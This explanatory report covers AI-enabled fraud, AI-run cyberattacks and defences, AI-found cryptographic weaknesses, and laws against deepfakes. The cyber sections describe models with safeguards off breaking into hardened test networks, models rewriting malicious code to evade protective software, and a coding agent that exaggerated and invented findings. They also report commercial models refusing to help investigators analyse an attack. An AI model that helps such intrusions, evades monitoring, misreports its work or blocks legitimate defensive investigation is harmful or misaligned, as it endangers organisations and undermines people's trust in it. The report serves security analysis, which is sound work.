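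### Getting the money back

In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and helped banks freeze $679 million (58%) of it. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. The team can do little when victims report late or when the money has left the banking system. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank that can reverse the payment.

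Reimbursement protects the victim even when the criminal keeps the money. British banks returned £354.3 million to victims of authorised payment scams in 2025, about 61% of the losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to reimburse eligible victims, and the sending and receiving companies share the cost. This gives the receiving company a reason to watch for accounts that criminals use.

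The rule may also have reduced fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator that found lower fraud losses and a net benefit in the first year. UK Finance, whose members pay the reimbursements, says the reimbursements are not stopping the fraud, and its figures show authorised fraud losses rising by £92 million in 2025. The two sets of figures may cover different periods and payments, and losses could have risen more without the rule.

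### How much of the fraud used AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier, caused $3.05 billion in losses, of which only $30 million was AI-related.

These figures are probably too low, because victims usually cannot tell whether AI wrote an email. The FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The figures could also include some complaints that mention AI but describe scams that would have succeeded without it. UK Finance classifies fraud by the type of scam, so its main figures do not show how much of it involves AI. Bengio and colleagues find that harm from AI-generated scams is well documented but that systematic data on its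 extent are limited.

News reports sometimes fill this gap with guesswork. City AM treats the fact that two-thirds of authorised scams began online as a sign that criminals are using AI, but a scam can begin online without it. Counts by security vendors are also weak evidence. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reported 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by only 7% across UK Finance's members. Outsiders cannot tell whether the banks stopped more attempts or the software labelled more activity as scams.

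The banks' own figure for prevented fraud should also be read with caution. UK Finance says its members stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, but attributes part of the increase to more attacks. A criminal who fails with one stolen card and succeeds with another adds to both the prevented total and the losses.

### Do keys and second channels last longer?

Controls that rely on a device, a secret key or a second channel should stay effective longer than checks of appearance, because a more convincing imitation still does not produce the right key. Payment cards have the longest record. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on older cards, but chips are much harder to copy. UK Finance credits chips with a long fall in counterfeit card fraud that began in 2008. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and most of the remaining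 fraud takes place in countries that have not yet adopted chips.

But criminals also turned to purchases that need only the card's details. Such fraud cases in Britain more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.2 million. Banks responded with one-time passcodes, often sent to the customer's phone. Criminals now get around this check by tricking some customers into revealing the codes. The codes have still had some effect. Average losses per case fell from £300 to £132, and total losses barely changed.

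A passkey, a cryptographic key that stays in the customer's device or password manager, removes this weakness because there is no code to read out. The chip in a passport carries a digital signature that software can verify without judging the document's appearance. Neither prevents a scam in which the real customer logs in on their own phone and pays a fraudster. The Arup employee was also a real employee with authority to pay.

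The evidence therefore suggests that keys and known channels work well against forgery and impersonation, including the kinds that AI makes easier. They are much less effective against persuasion, which is causing growing losses in Britain. Call-backs protect companies from false instructions, but a victim of an investment scam may call the fraudster back and hear what they expect to hear.

### The price of delay and exclusion

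Every control that stops a fraudster also inconveniences honest customers. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank holds 80% of fraudulent payments and 1% of the others, it delays about 125 honest payments for every fraudulent one. The average authorised fraud in Britain cost about £2,320 in 2025. If the delays stopped half of the held frauds, they would save £1,160 per held fraud, so they would be worthwhile only if each delay cost an honest customer less than about £9. For £300,000 house purchases with the same error rates, the limit would be £1,200. Long delays therefore make most sense for large payments, especially to new recipients, although a late payment can also cause a buyer to lose a house.

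Identity checks can shut out genuine users. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's Login.gov service, tested five remote identity checks on 3,991 people, according to ID Tech's *Two of five IDV vendors show no bias in equity-focused GSA study*. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that the best two rejected 10.5% and 14.3% of genuine users. Each of those two performed about equally well across demographic groups, while another worked less well for people with darker skin. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that one product rejected more than half of genuine users.

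At a rate of 10.5%, a benefits agency that checked the identities of a million eligible people would wrongly reject 105,000 of them. Some could try again or visit an office, but people without a recent phone, an accepted document or an office nearby might lose access to money they are owed.

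## Can organisations detect and block cyberattacks carried out with AI?

A well-run organisation can still stop some AI-run attacks, but good barriers alone may no longer keep the best models out. In tests reported in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run, though no defenders were on duty to respond. In the most similar test that included defenders, AI defenders greatly reduced AI attackers' success, sometimes to zero. Most successful real-world intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses, which AI lets attackers find faster and more cheaply.

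### Many steps, many chances to notice

An intruder who gets into one office computer has usually gained little. They still have to find out what else is on the network, obtain the rights to use it, reach the valuable systems, and then copy, damage or lock something. Most organisations rely on the same few defences against this:

- Patching means installing the fixes that software makers publish for known flaws.
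- Separated networks keep, for instance, a water company's office computers apart from the machines that run its pumps.
- Limited privileges give each person and program only the access they need, so a stolen password opens fewer doors.
- Monitoring software records activity and raises alerts, which staff then investigate.
- Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the key.

Monitoring is detection, and the other measures are barriers. The two support each other, because a barrier that only slows an intruder gives the monitoring staff more time.

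Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and each step independently has a 10% chance of prompting a response. The intruder finishes undisturbed 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If staff ignore nine out of ten alerts from the same monitoring software, the chance of a response at each step drops to 1%, and the intruder finishes undisturbed 82% of the time.

AI can also save an intruder time. In Lohn's model of delay, an intruder who faced five layers of defence got through undiscovered about 0.7% of the time. If AI made that intruder ten times as fast and the defenders did not speed up, the figure would rise to 61% (e^(−0.5)).

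### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive research and keeps its office, management and research systems separate. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines looks for signs of attack. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to gain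 administrative control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive said he had expected it to hold for a lot longer. Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

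The most important caveat about detection is that nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically and did not stop either model, but no person or AI system was there to act on any alerts. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a vigilant security team plenty of time to intervene if something drew its attention. The test therefore shows that these barriers can fail when nobody is monitoring them, but not whether a staffed organisation would have caught the models.

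AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. They better indicate what a skilled person might do after getting past the safeguards, or what open-weight models may be able to do once they catch up.

A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access from the start than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

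Zero Energy differs from a real company in other ways that make the result harder to interpret. It has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, including for security. It also has no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that often gives intruders an easy way in. The models could have done better with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

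Before this test, Woodward and Rogoyski argued that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy is evidence that AI can create such access, though the configuration mistake weakens that evidence.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with undiscovered flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

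### Tests with someone defending

The closest published test of AI attackers against active defenders is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026). It ran an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI agents that secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. The attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% with them.

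| Simulated network | Attacker alone | With the best-performing AI defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | All goals | None |
| Larger network, 30 machines | All goals | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines compromised | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines compromised | About 6, with progress three times slower |

Detection and response need separate tests, as the results from a smaller defending model show. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of systems it was meant to protect. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

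The test has limits that probably favour the defenders. On the two networks at the top of the table, the most effective arrangement gave one agent full control of every machine, which few real security teams have. The agents also strengthened the machines while they looked for intruders, so the results reflect better barriers as well as detection. The researchers counted captured machines and files but not false alarms, so an agent that kept disconnecting innocent employees might still score well. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or simulated networks.

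Tests on real organisations have used human attackers. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent the same team against two organisations at the same time, a provider of government services and a water system operator. Staff at the water operator disconnected the three affected computers after 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The test could continue only by assuming that a break-in had succeeded, and staff caught the testers again on their way to the plant's control systems.

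At the other organisation, the monitoring software raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms, many with a higher priority, buried them. Several security teams used separate products and could not see each other's screens. Nobody disconnected anything, and the testers eventually read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

The testers nonetheless took over the central system of accounts at both organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one of the two contained the first intrusion. Good detection limited how far the testers got and how long they had. For a water company, that could be the difference between losing some files and losing control of its pumps. Two organisations are too few to show how common either outcome is.

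AI attackers may be easier to notice than human ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that the models of the time tended to be "noisy" and fairly easy to detect. That advantage may not last, because in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated attacks, some models altered their own malicious code to get past protective software. Testing the models of late 2026 against a staffed security team would best answer the question, but no such test appears to have been published.

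### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use the same models attackers use to find flaws first. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems worked on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 77% of those flaws and patched 61%. Much stronger models have come out since, so defenders can probably do better now.

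AI has also found flaws that attackers were about to use. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent discovered a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which specialists used leading models to search the British government's public code for unknown flaws.

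Once an attack is under way, AI can help staff work through the alerts. Companies that monitor networks for others report that it has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, though they are selling the service. If they are right, AI addresses the failure that CISA's testers found at the government services body, where staff could not tell real alerts from false ones. But a faster investigation is useful only if someone has the authority to disconnect a machine. IBM found in 2024 that breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organisations that used AI extensively for security, but those organisations may already have had more money and better staff.

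The NCSC has argued that AI can improve computer security overall if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. Its Cyber Shield plan would have some AI agents search for weaknesses while others defend the same systems. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that attacks would probably grow as a result, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

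The two positions are compatible, since one describes what defenders could achieve and the other describes how hard it is to achieve. A mistake usually does more harm when a defender makes it. An attacker whose agent fails can try again, but if a hospital's agent disconnects the wrong computer, as the small model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* might have done, doctors may lose access to patient records.

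Safeguards on commercial models can put defenders at a further disadvantage. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Siddik, 2026, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*). Managed access helps only security teams that a developer has already checked, because a company that applies during an attack may get access too late.

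### Between the fix and its installation

Finding more flaws creates more work for everyone who runs software. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October 2026, or over 30 a day. These figures come from a speech by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

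Whenever a software maker publishes a fix, attackers also learn that the flaw exists. Suppose a company needs 14 days to test and install the update. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company will be protected in time, but if they need only one day, it will be exposed for 13 days.

AI makes exploits cheaper for attackers to develop. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* (Fussell, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which the company's Mythos model produced working Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has built exploits from published Firefox fixes before users received the update. Because both results come from researchers, they show how fast attackers could move rather than how fast most do. The NCSC is planning for the faster attacks that AI could allow. After the Zero Energy result, it advised organisations to expose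 fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

Many organisations cannot keep their systems patched. A factory may have to stop production to restart a machine after installing a fix, and a small council may have one technician for everything. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer publishes fixes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on these "trailing-edge" organisations, which cannot afford or operate AI defences but face attackers who have AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

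The cost of skilled labour has perhaps also given smaller organisations some protection, because experienced intruders had more worthwhile targets than, say, a village school. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, one attempt on each of 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Most real networks are probably easier to attack, so the total could be much lower. Attackers who can afford to try every network have less reason to skip small, poorly defended organisations.

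In September 2026 and again in early November, officials had seen record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes their advantage to speed, scale, persistence and lower cost. The total number of attacks has not necessarily risen, because some attackers may only have switched to AI tools.

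Patching, separated networks and limited privileges still work against the attacks the NCSC describes, whether a person or a machine carries them out. But when attackers use AI, an organisation that neglects these measures has less time before an attacker notices.

### How well can anyone see AI's part in an attack?

The best-documented AI-run attack is known only because the attackers used a commercial service. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty companies and government bodies and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its own coding agent had done 80% to 90% of the practical work. Human operators made only a few of the decisions, but they had to check the agent's findings because it exaggerated and sometimes invented results. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

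Anthropic could describe the campaign in this detail because it had records of what the attackers asked its model to do. It would not have had those records if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. The victims would have had only the traces left on their networks, which rarely prove that the attackers used AI. Activity too fast for a human is one clue, but ordinary automated tools can also produce it.

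The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources of evidence and considers how long each will remain useful.

| Source | What it can show | Why it may show less in future |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | What a model can do under controlled conditions | Models soon pass each new test, and some results stay private |
| Defenders' searches for flaws | How models perform on real software | Companies publish what suits them |
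| Free AI hacking tools | The least that attackers have available | Their makers may sell or withhold them |
| Criminal forums | What criminals want and what they pay | Skilled attackers seldom post there, and others may move to private channels |
| Investigations after an attack | Traces of AI in logs and malicious software | Attackers can hide the traces or fake them |
| AI developers' records | Exactly what a user asked a hosted model to do | Attackers can switch to open-weight models or divide the work among several companies |

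The essay describes better prospects for measuring what AI can do than for learning how attackers use it. It recommends decoy systems that attract AI attackers and record their behaviour, and a public body that combines warning signs from AI developers, cloud companies and others that run infrastructure for AI agents. Evidence from victims is harder to collect, since they report only 15% of cybercrime to the police, according to a US Department of Justice finding cited in the essay.

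AI's role in a theft can remain open to dispute even after a thorough investigation. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

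The attackers in the Binance theft hijacked an AI tool that belonged to the company. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, better hacking models contributed little, and the theft is mainly a warning about the privileges companies give their AI tools. An AI tool that can act on a company's systems needs the same limits and monitoring as an employee with the same access.

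The difference affects which defences to choose. Stricter safeguards on commercial models would do little against thieves who take over a tool inside the company, but it could help to put tighter limits on what that tool is allowed to do, even if nobody ever finds out how much AI the thieves used themselves.

### When encryption fails

Encryption protects data even when every other barrier has failed, because a thief who copies an encrypted file cannot read it. Related methods produce the digital signatures used to check whether a software update or a passkey is genuine. These methods, known together as cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster way to solve them, protection that has lasted for decades can weaken within a day.

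AI has begun to find such shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, but a model working with one researcher effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Halving a method's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of operations needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the discovery harmed no one.

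The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that the two companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected methods or explain how to exploit the weaknesses. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are unaffected.

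Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that one method common in online finance remains unbroken. Without knowing which methods are affected, most organisations cannot tell how much of their data is at risk.

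Secrecy gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies reached their results independently, so a third developer or a state could secretly do the same. Both companies now plan to finish their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change.

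Monitoring does little against this kind of failure. An intruder on a network may set off an alert, but someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago can decrypt them on their own computer without the victim finding out. New encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it, so each month of delay puts more medical records, diplomatic messages and other data that must stay secret for decades at risk.

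Computers use digital signatures to decide which updates to trust. If a weakness let an attacker forge these signatures, the attacker might be able to disguise malicious software as a security fix. Neither company has disclosed whether signatures are among the affected methods.

The newer standards are the best replacement available, but HAWK was also meant to resist quantum computers and failed before anyone used it. Organisations therefore need systems that let them replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding everything. Large technology companies can send such a change to millions of devices in an ordinary update. A hospital scanner or water pump that no longer receives updates will keep its old cryptography until someone replaces the machine.

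## Do laws and the threat of punishment reduce AI-enabled misuse?

Laws against sexual deepfakes have sent a few people to prison and given platforms new duties, but there is little evidence yet that they have reduced the number of victims. Offenders who hide their names or live abroad are unlikely to be arrested. Laws probably work better against companies, because a company has an address, assets and a business to protect.

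### What a law can target

Laws can punish people who misuse AI, place duties on the platforms and developers whose services they use, or ban the supply of harmful tools. Lawmakers have tried all three against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and they have gone further there than with other kinds of AI misuse.

Punishment works mainly by deterring people, although prison also stops an offender for a time. Legal duties can limit harm even when nobody finds the offender, as when a platform must delete an image within two days. A ban on supplying a tool makes it harder to find, which matters most for people who would not go to much trouble to get one.

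### Why the chance of getting caught matters

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences deters little additional crime. People who expect to get away with a crime have no reason to think about the sentence, and many give little weight to a penalty that may come years later. Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, so applying it to deepfakes is an inference, though a reasonable one.

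A case can fail at several stages before conviction. Suppose that victims report 20% of offences, police identify the offender in 30% of those cases, half of the identified offenders live within reach of the courts, and half of those within reach are convicted. The chance of punishment is then 1.5% (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). Doubling the maximum sentence would not change that chance, but it would double to 3% if platforms handed over enough data to raise the identification rate to 60%.

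AI can also lower each offender's risk by increasing the number of offenders. If police can complete 1,000 cases a year and there are 50,000 offenders, each has a 2% chance of facing a case. If easy-to-use tools raise the number to 500,000 and police capacity stays the same, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the maximum penalties for sexual deepfakes of adults.

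| Place | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Distributing | 10 years |
| South Korea | Creating | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing or watching | 3 years |
| Australia (federal law) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the material |
| United States (federal law) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing | 1 year |

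Sentences can be far below these limits. The first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 federal law was a law student who had altered a teenage girl's graduation photo when he was 18. He pleaded guilty to offences that ended in February 2025, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that he avoided jail when he was sentenced in October 2026, after the judge found no malicious motive. The threat of up to seven years in prison did not stop him, but one case cannot show how many other people it discouraged.

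### American and British law in late 2026

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, real or AI-made intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to give victims a way to request removal. They must delete the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, or risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

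If each ignored request counted as one violation, 1,000 of them could cost a platform $53 million, which would ruin most small websites. But a platform has to act only after somebody complains, and a new fake of the same person does not count as an identical copy, so the victim has to find it and make another request. The Act also does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it private.

England and Wales went further on 6 February 2026, when it became an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) explains that asking is an offence even if no image results. Parliament had passed the measure almost eight months earlier, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less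 serious crimes, can try the offence.

Sharing such images was already illegal in Britain. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for failing to deal with them. DLA Piper also described a proposal in April 2026 to require removal within 48 hours and use digital fingerprints to block repeat uploads.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets the makers of "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that section 99 makes it a crime to supply AI tools for this purpose. The Home Office gave police guidance on the new offences on 15 October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), so it is too early to expect results.

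### Prosecutions so far

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, an Ohio man, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he had made more than 700 images and posted them to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Most of the sentence probably reflects those crimes, since the Act's maximum for images of adults is two years.

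His case is poor evidence that the threat of punishment deters misuse, because he continued to stalk and harass his victims after local police charged and released him in January 2025. They charged him again in April, and more women reported him in June, when the FBI took over. The harassment presumably stopped only once he was in custody. The federal law still mattered, because Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes.

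England's first conviction for creating deepfakes came in June 2026. Computer Weekly reports that police found the offender through monitoring software installed on his phone because of an earlier conviction. Few people have such software, and if a creator shows an image to nobody, the victim may never learn of it. The conviction therefore does not suggest that other creators face much risk of being caught.

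British police have had more trouble with images made using Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X. *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (Felicity, 2026) reports that several investigations failed to identify or prosecute anyone. Police could not get information from X, trace anonymous users or pursue suspects overseas, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026). These obstacles make punishment less likely, and a longer maximum sentence would not remove them.

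Companies can sometimes identify the users themselves. In July 2026, xAI sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children that he had allegedly made with its chatbot, Grok (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could let police with a warrant trace a model's text to its user. Knowing this might deter some users, but tracing would not help with an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

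Even successful cases take a long time. Police in Hampshire learned in January 2024 of a website with more than 100 doctored images of one woman. In July 2026, the prosecutor's chambers, 2KBW, announced a prison sentence for the man responsible (*Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images*, 2026). Two and a half years is a long wait for a victim, and it weakens the link between crime and penalty in the minds of other offenders.

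Early convictions may also give a misleading picture of who commits these offences. If each offence carries an independent 1.5% chance of punishment, someone who offends once will almost certainly escape it, while someone who commits 50 offences has a 53% chance of being punished at least once (1 − 0.985⁵⁰). Courts will therefore see a larger share of prolific offenders than of the many people who try a nudify tool once or twice.

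### Removals, traffic and replacement sites

The US government has mostly reported on its own activity in connection with the removal duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to more than a dozen companies before the deadline, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and X, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026). In May, the FTC (2026) began enforcement, opened a website for complaints and sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with advice for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours.

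These steps may have made platforms respond faster, but letters and complaint forms do not measure that. Better evidence would be the share of valid requests that platforms met on time and how often the same images reappeared.

Closing websites is also an incomplete measure, as older cases show. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten were offline or unavailable in California, the city attorney's office said. But in July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The two traffic figures cover different sites, and one counts visits while the other counts visitors, so they cannot show whether total use rose or fell. They do suggest that other sites still had plenty of demand to meet.

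Closures can reduce use even when many customers move elsewhere. If a court closes sites that handle 60% of all visits and two-thirds of their visitors switch to a competitor, total use falls by 20%. To estimate the effect of enforcement, researchers would need to track traffic across the whole market, including apps, chatbots and messaging services, before and after it. The figures for 2024 and 2025 predate the FTC's power to enforce the removal duty, so they don't measure its effect.

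Grok is the clearest example of a large company changing its product under pressure. In late December 2025, xAI launched an image-editing feature, and users soon made millions of sexualised pictures of people, mostly women and girls, without their consent. It took weeks to bring this under control, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and within days X said it had stopped the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing.

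The change was incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on 15 January. In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The investigation probably added to the pressure on X, but its effect is hard to separate from that of public anger and criticism from ministers.

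### Duties and lawsuits against AI developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

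The rules could do the most good at the companies with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI broke some developers' models cheaply. If the Commission made those developers match the safeguards of the rest, users refused by one model would have fewer other models to try. The rules also apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, although no regulator can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Four months of enforcement is too short to show an effect on misuse.

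Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

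Much of this alleged harm happened to users who meant no harm to anyone else, so it falls outside misuse. The suits could still affect misuse if a court or settlement required better safeguards against requests for help with violence. They could also force OpenAI to disclose internal records of what it knew, which threat reports seldom include. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

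The suits that Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November against SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concern misuse more directly. The states allege that, to attract customers, executives removed standard safeguards from Grok and let users create sexual deepfakes, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A victory could make weak safeguards expensive, and the states would not have to find any anonymous users to win.

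### How far law can reach

Supporters of regulation can point out that even a careless or hostile website depends on ordinary companies. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 nudify sites it examined used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. Payment services and app stores can cut off a tool's income and customers, and they have much more to lose from a fine than the tool's anonymous owner. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfake videos, closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a few days earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the Act caused the closure.

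Law can also make other defences more common. StopNCII, a service that lets platforms block known intimate images by their digital fingerprints, works only on platforms that join. X has joined, but the British charity SWGfL, which runs the service, argues that a lack of regulation slows adoption elsewhere. A mandate can require every DNA supplier to screen orders. Governments can also act quickly against a hosted model. The June 2026 export directive, for example, led Anthropic to take two models offline.

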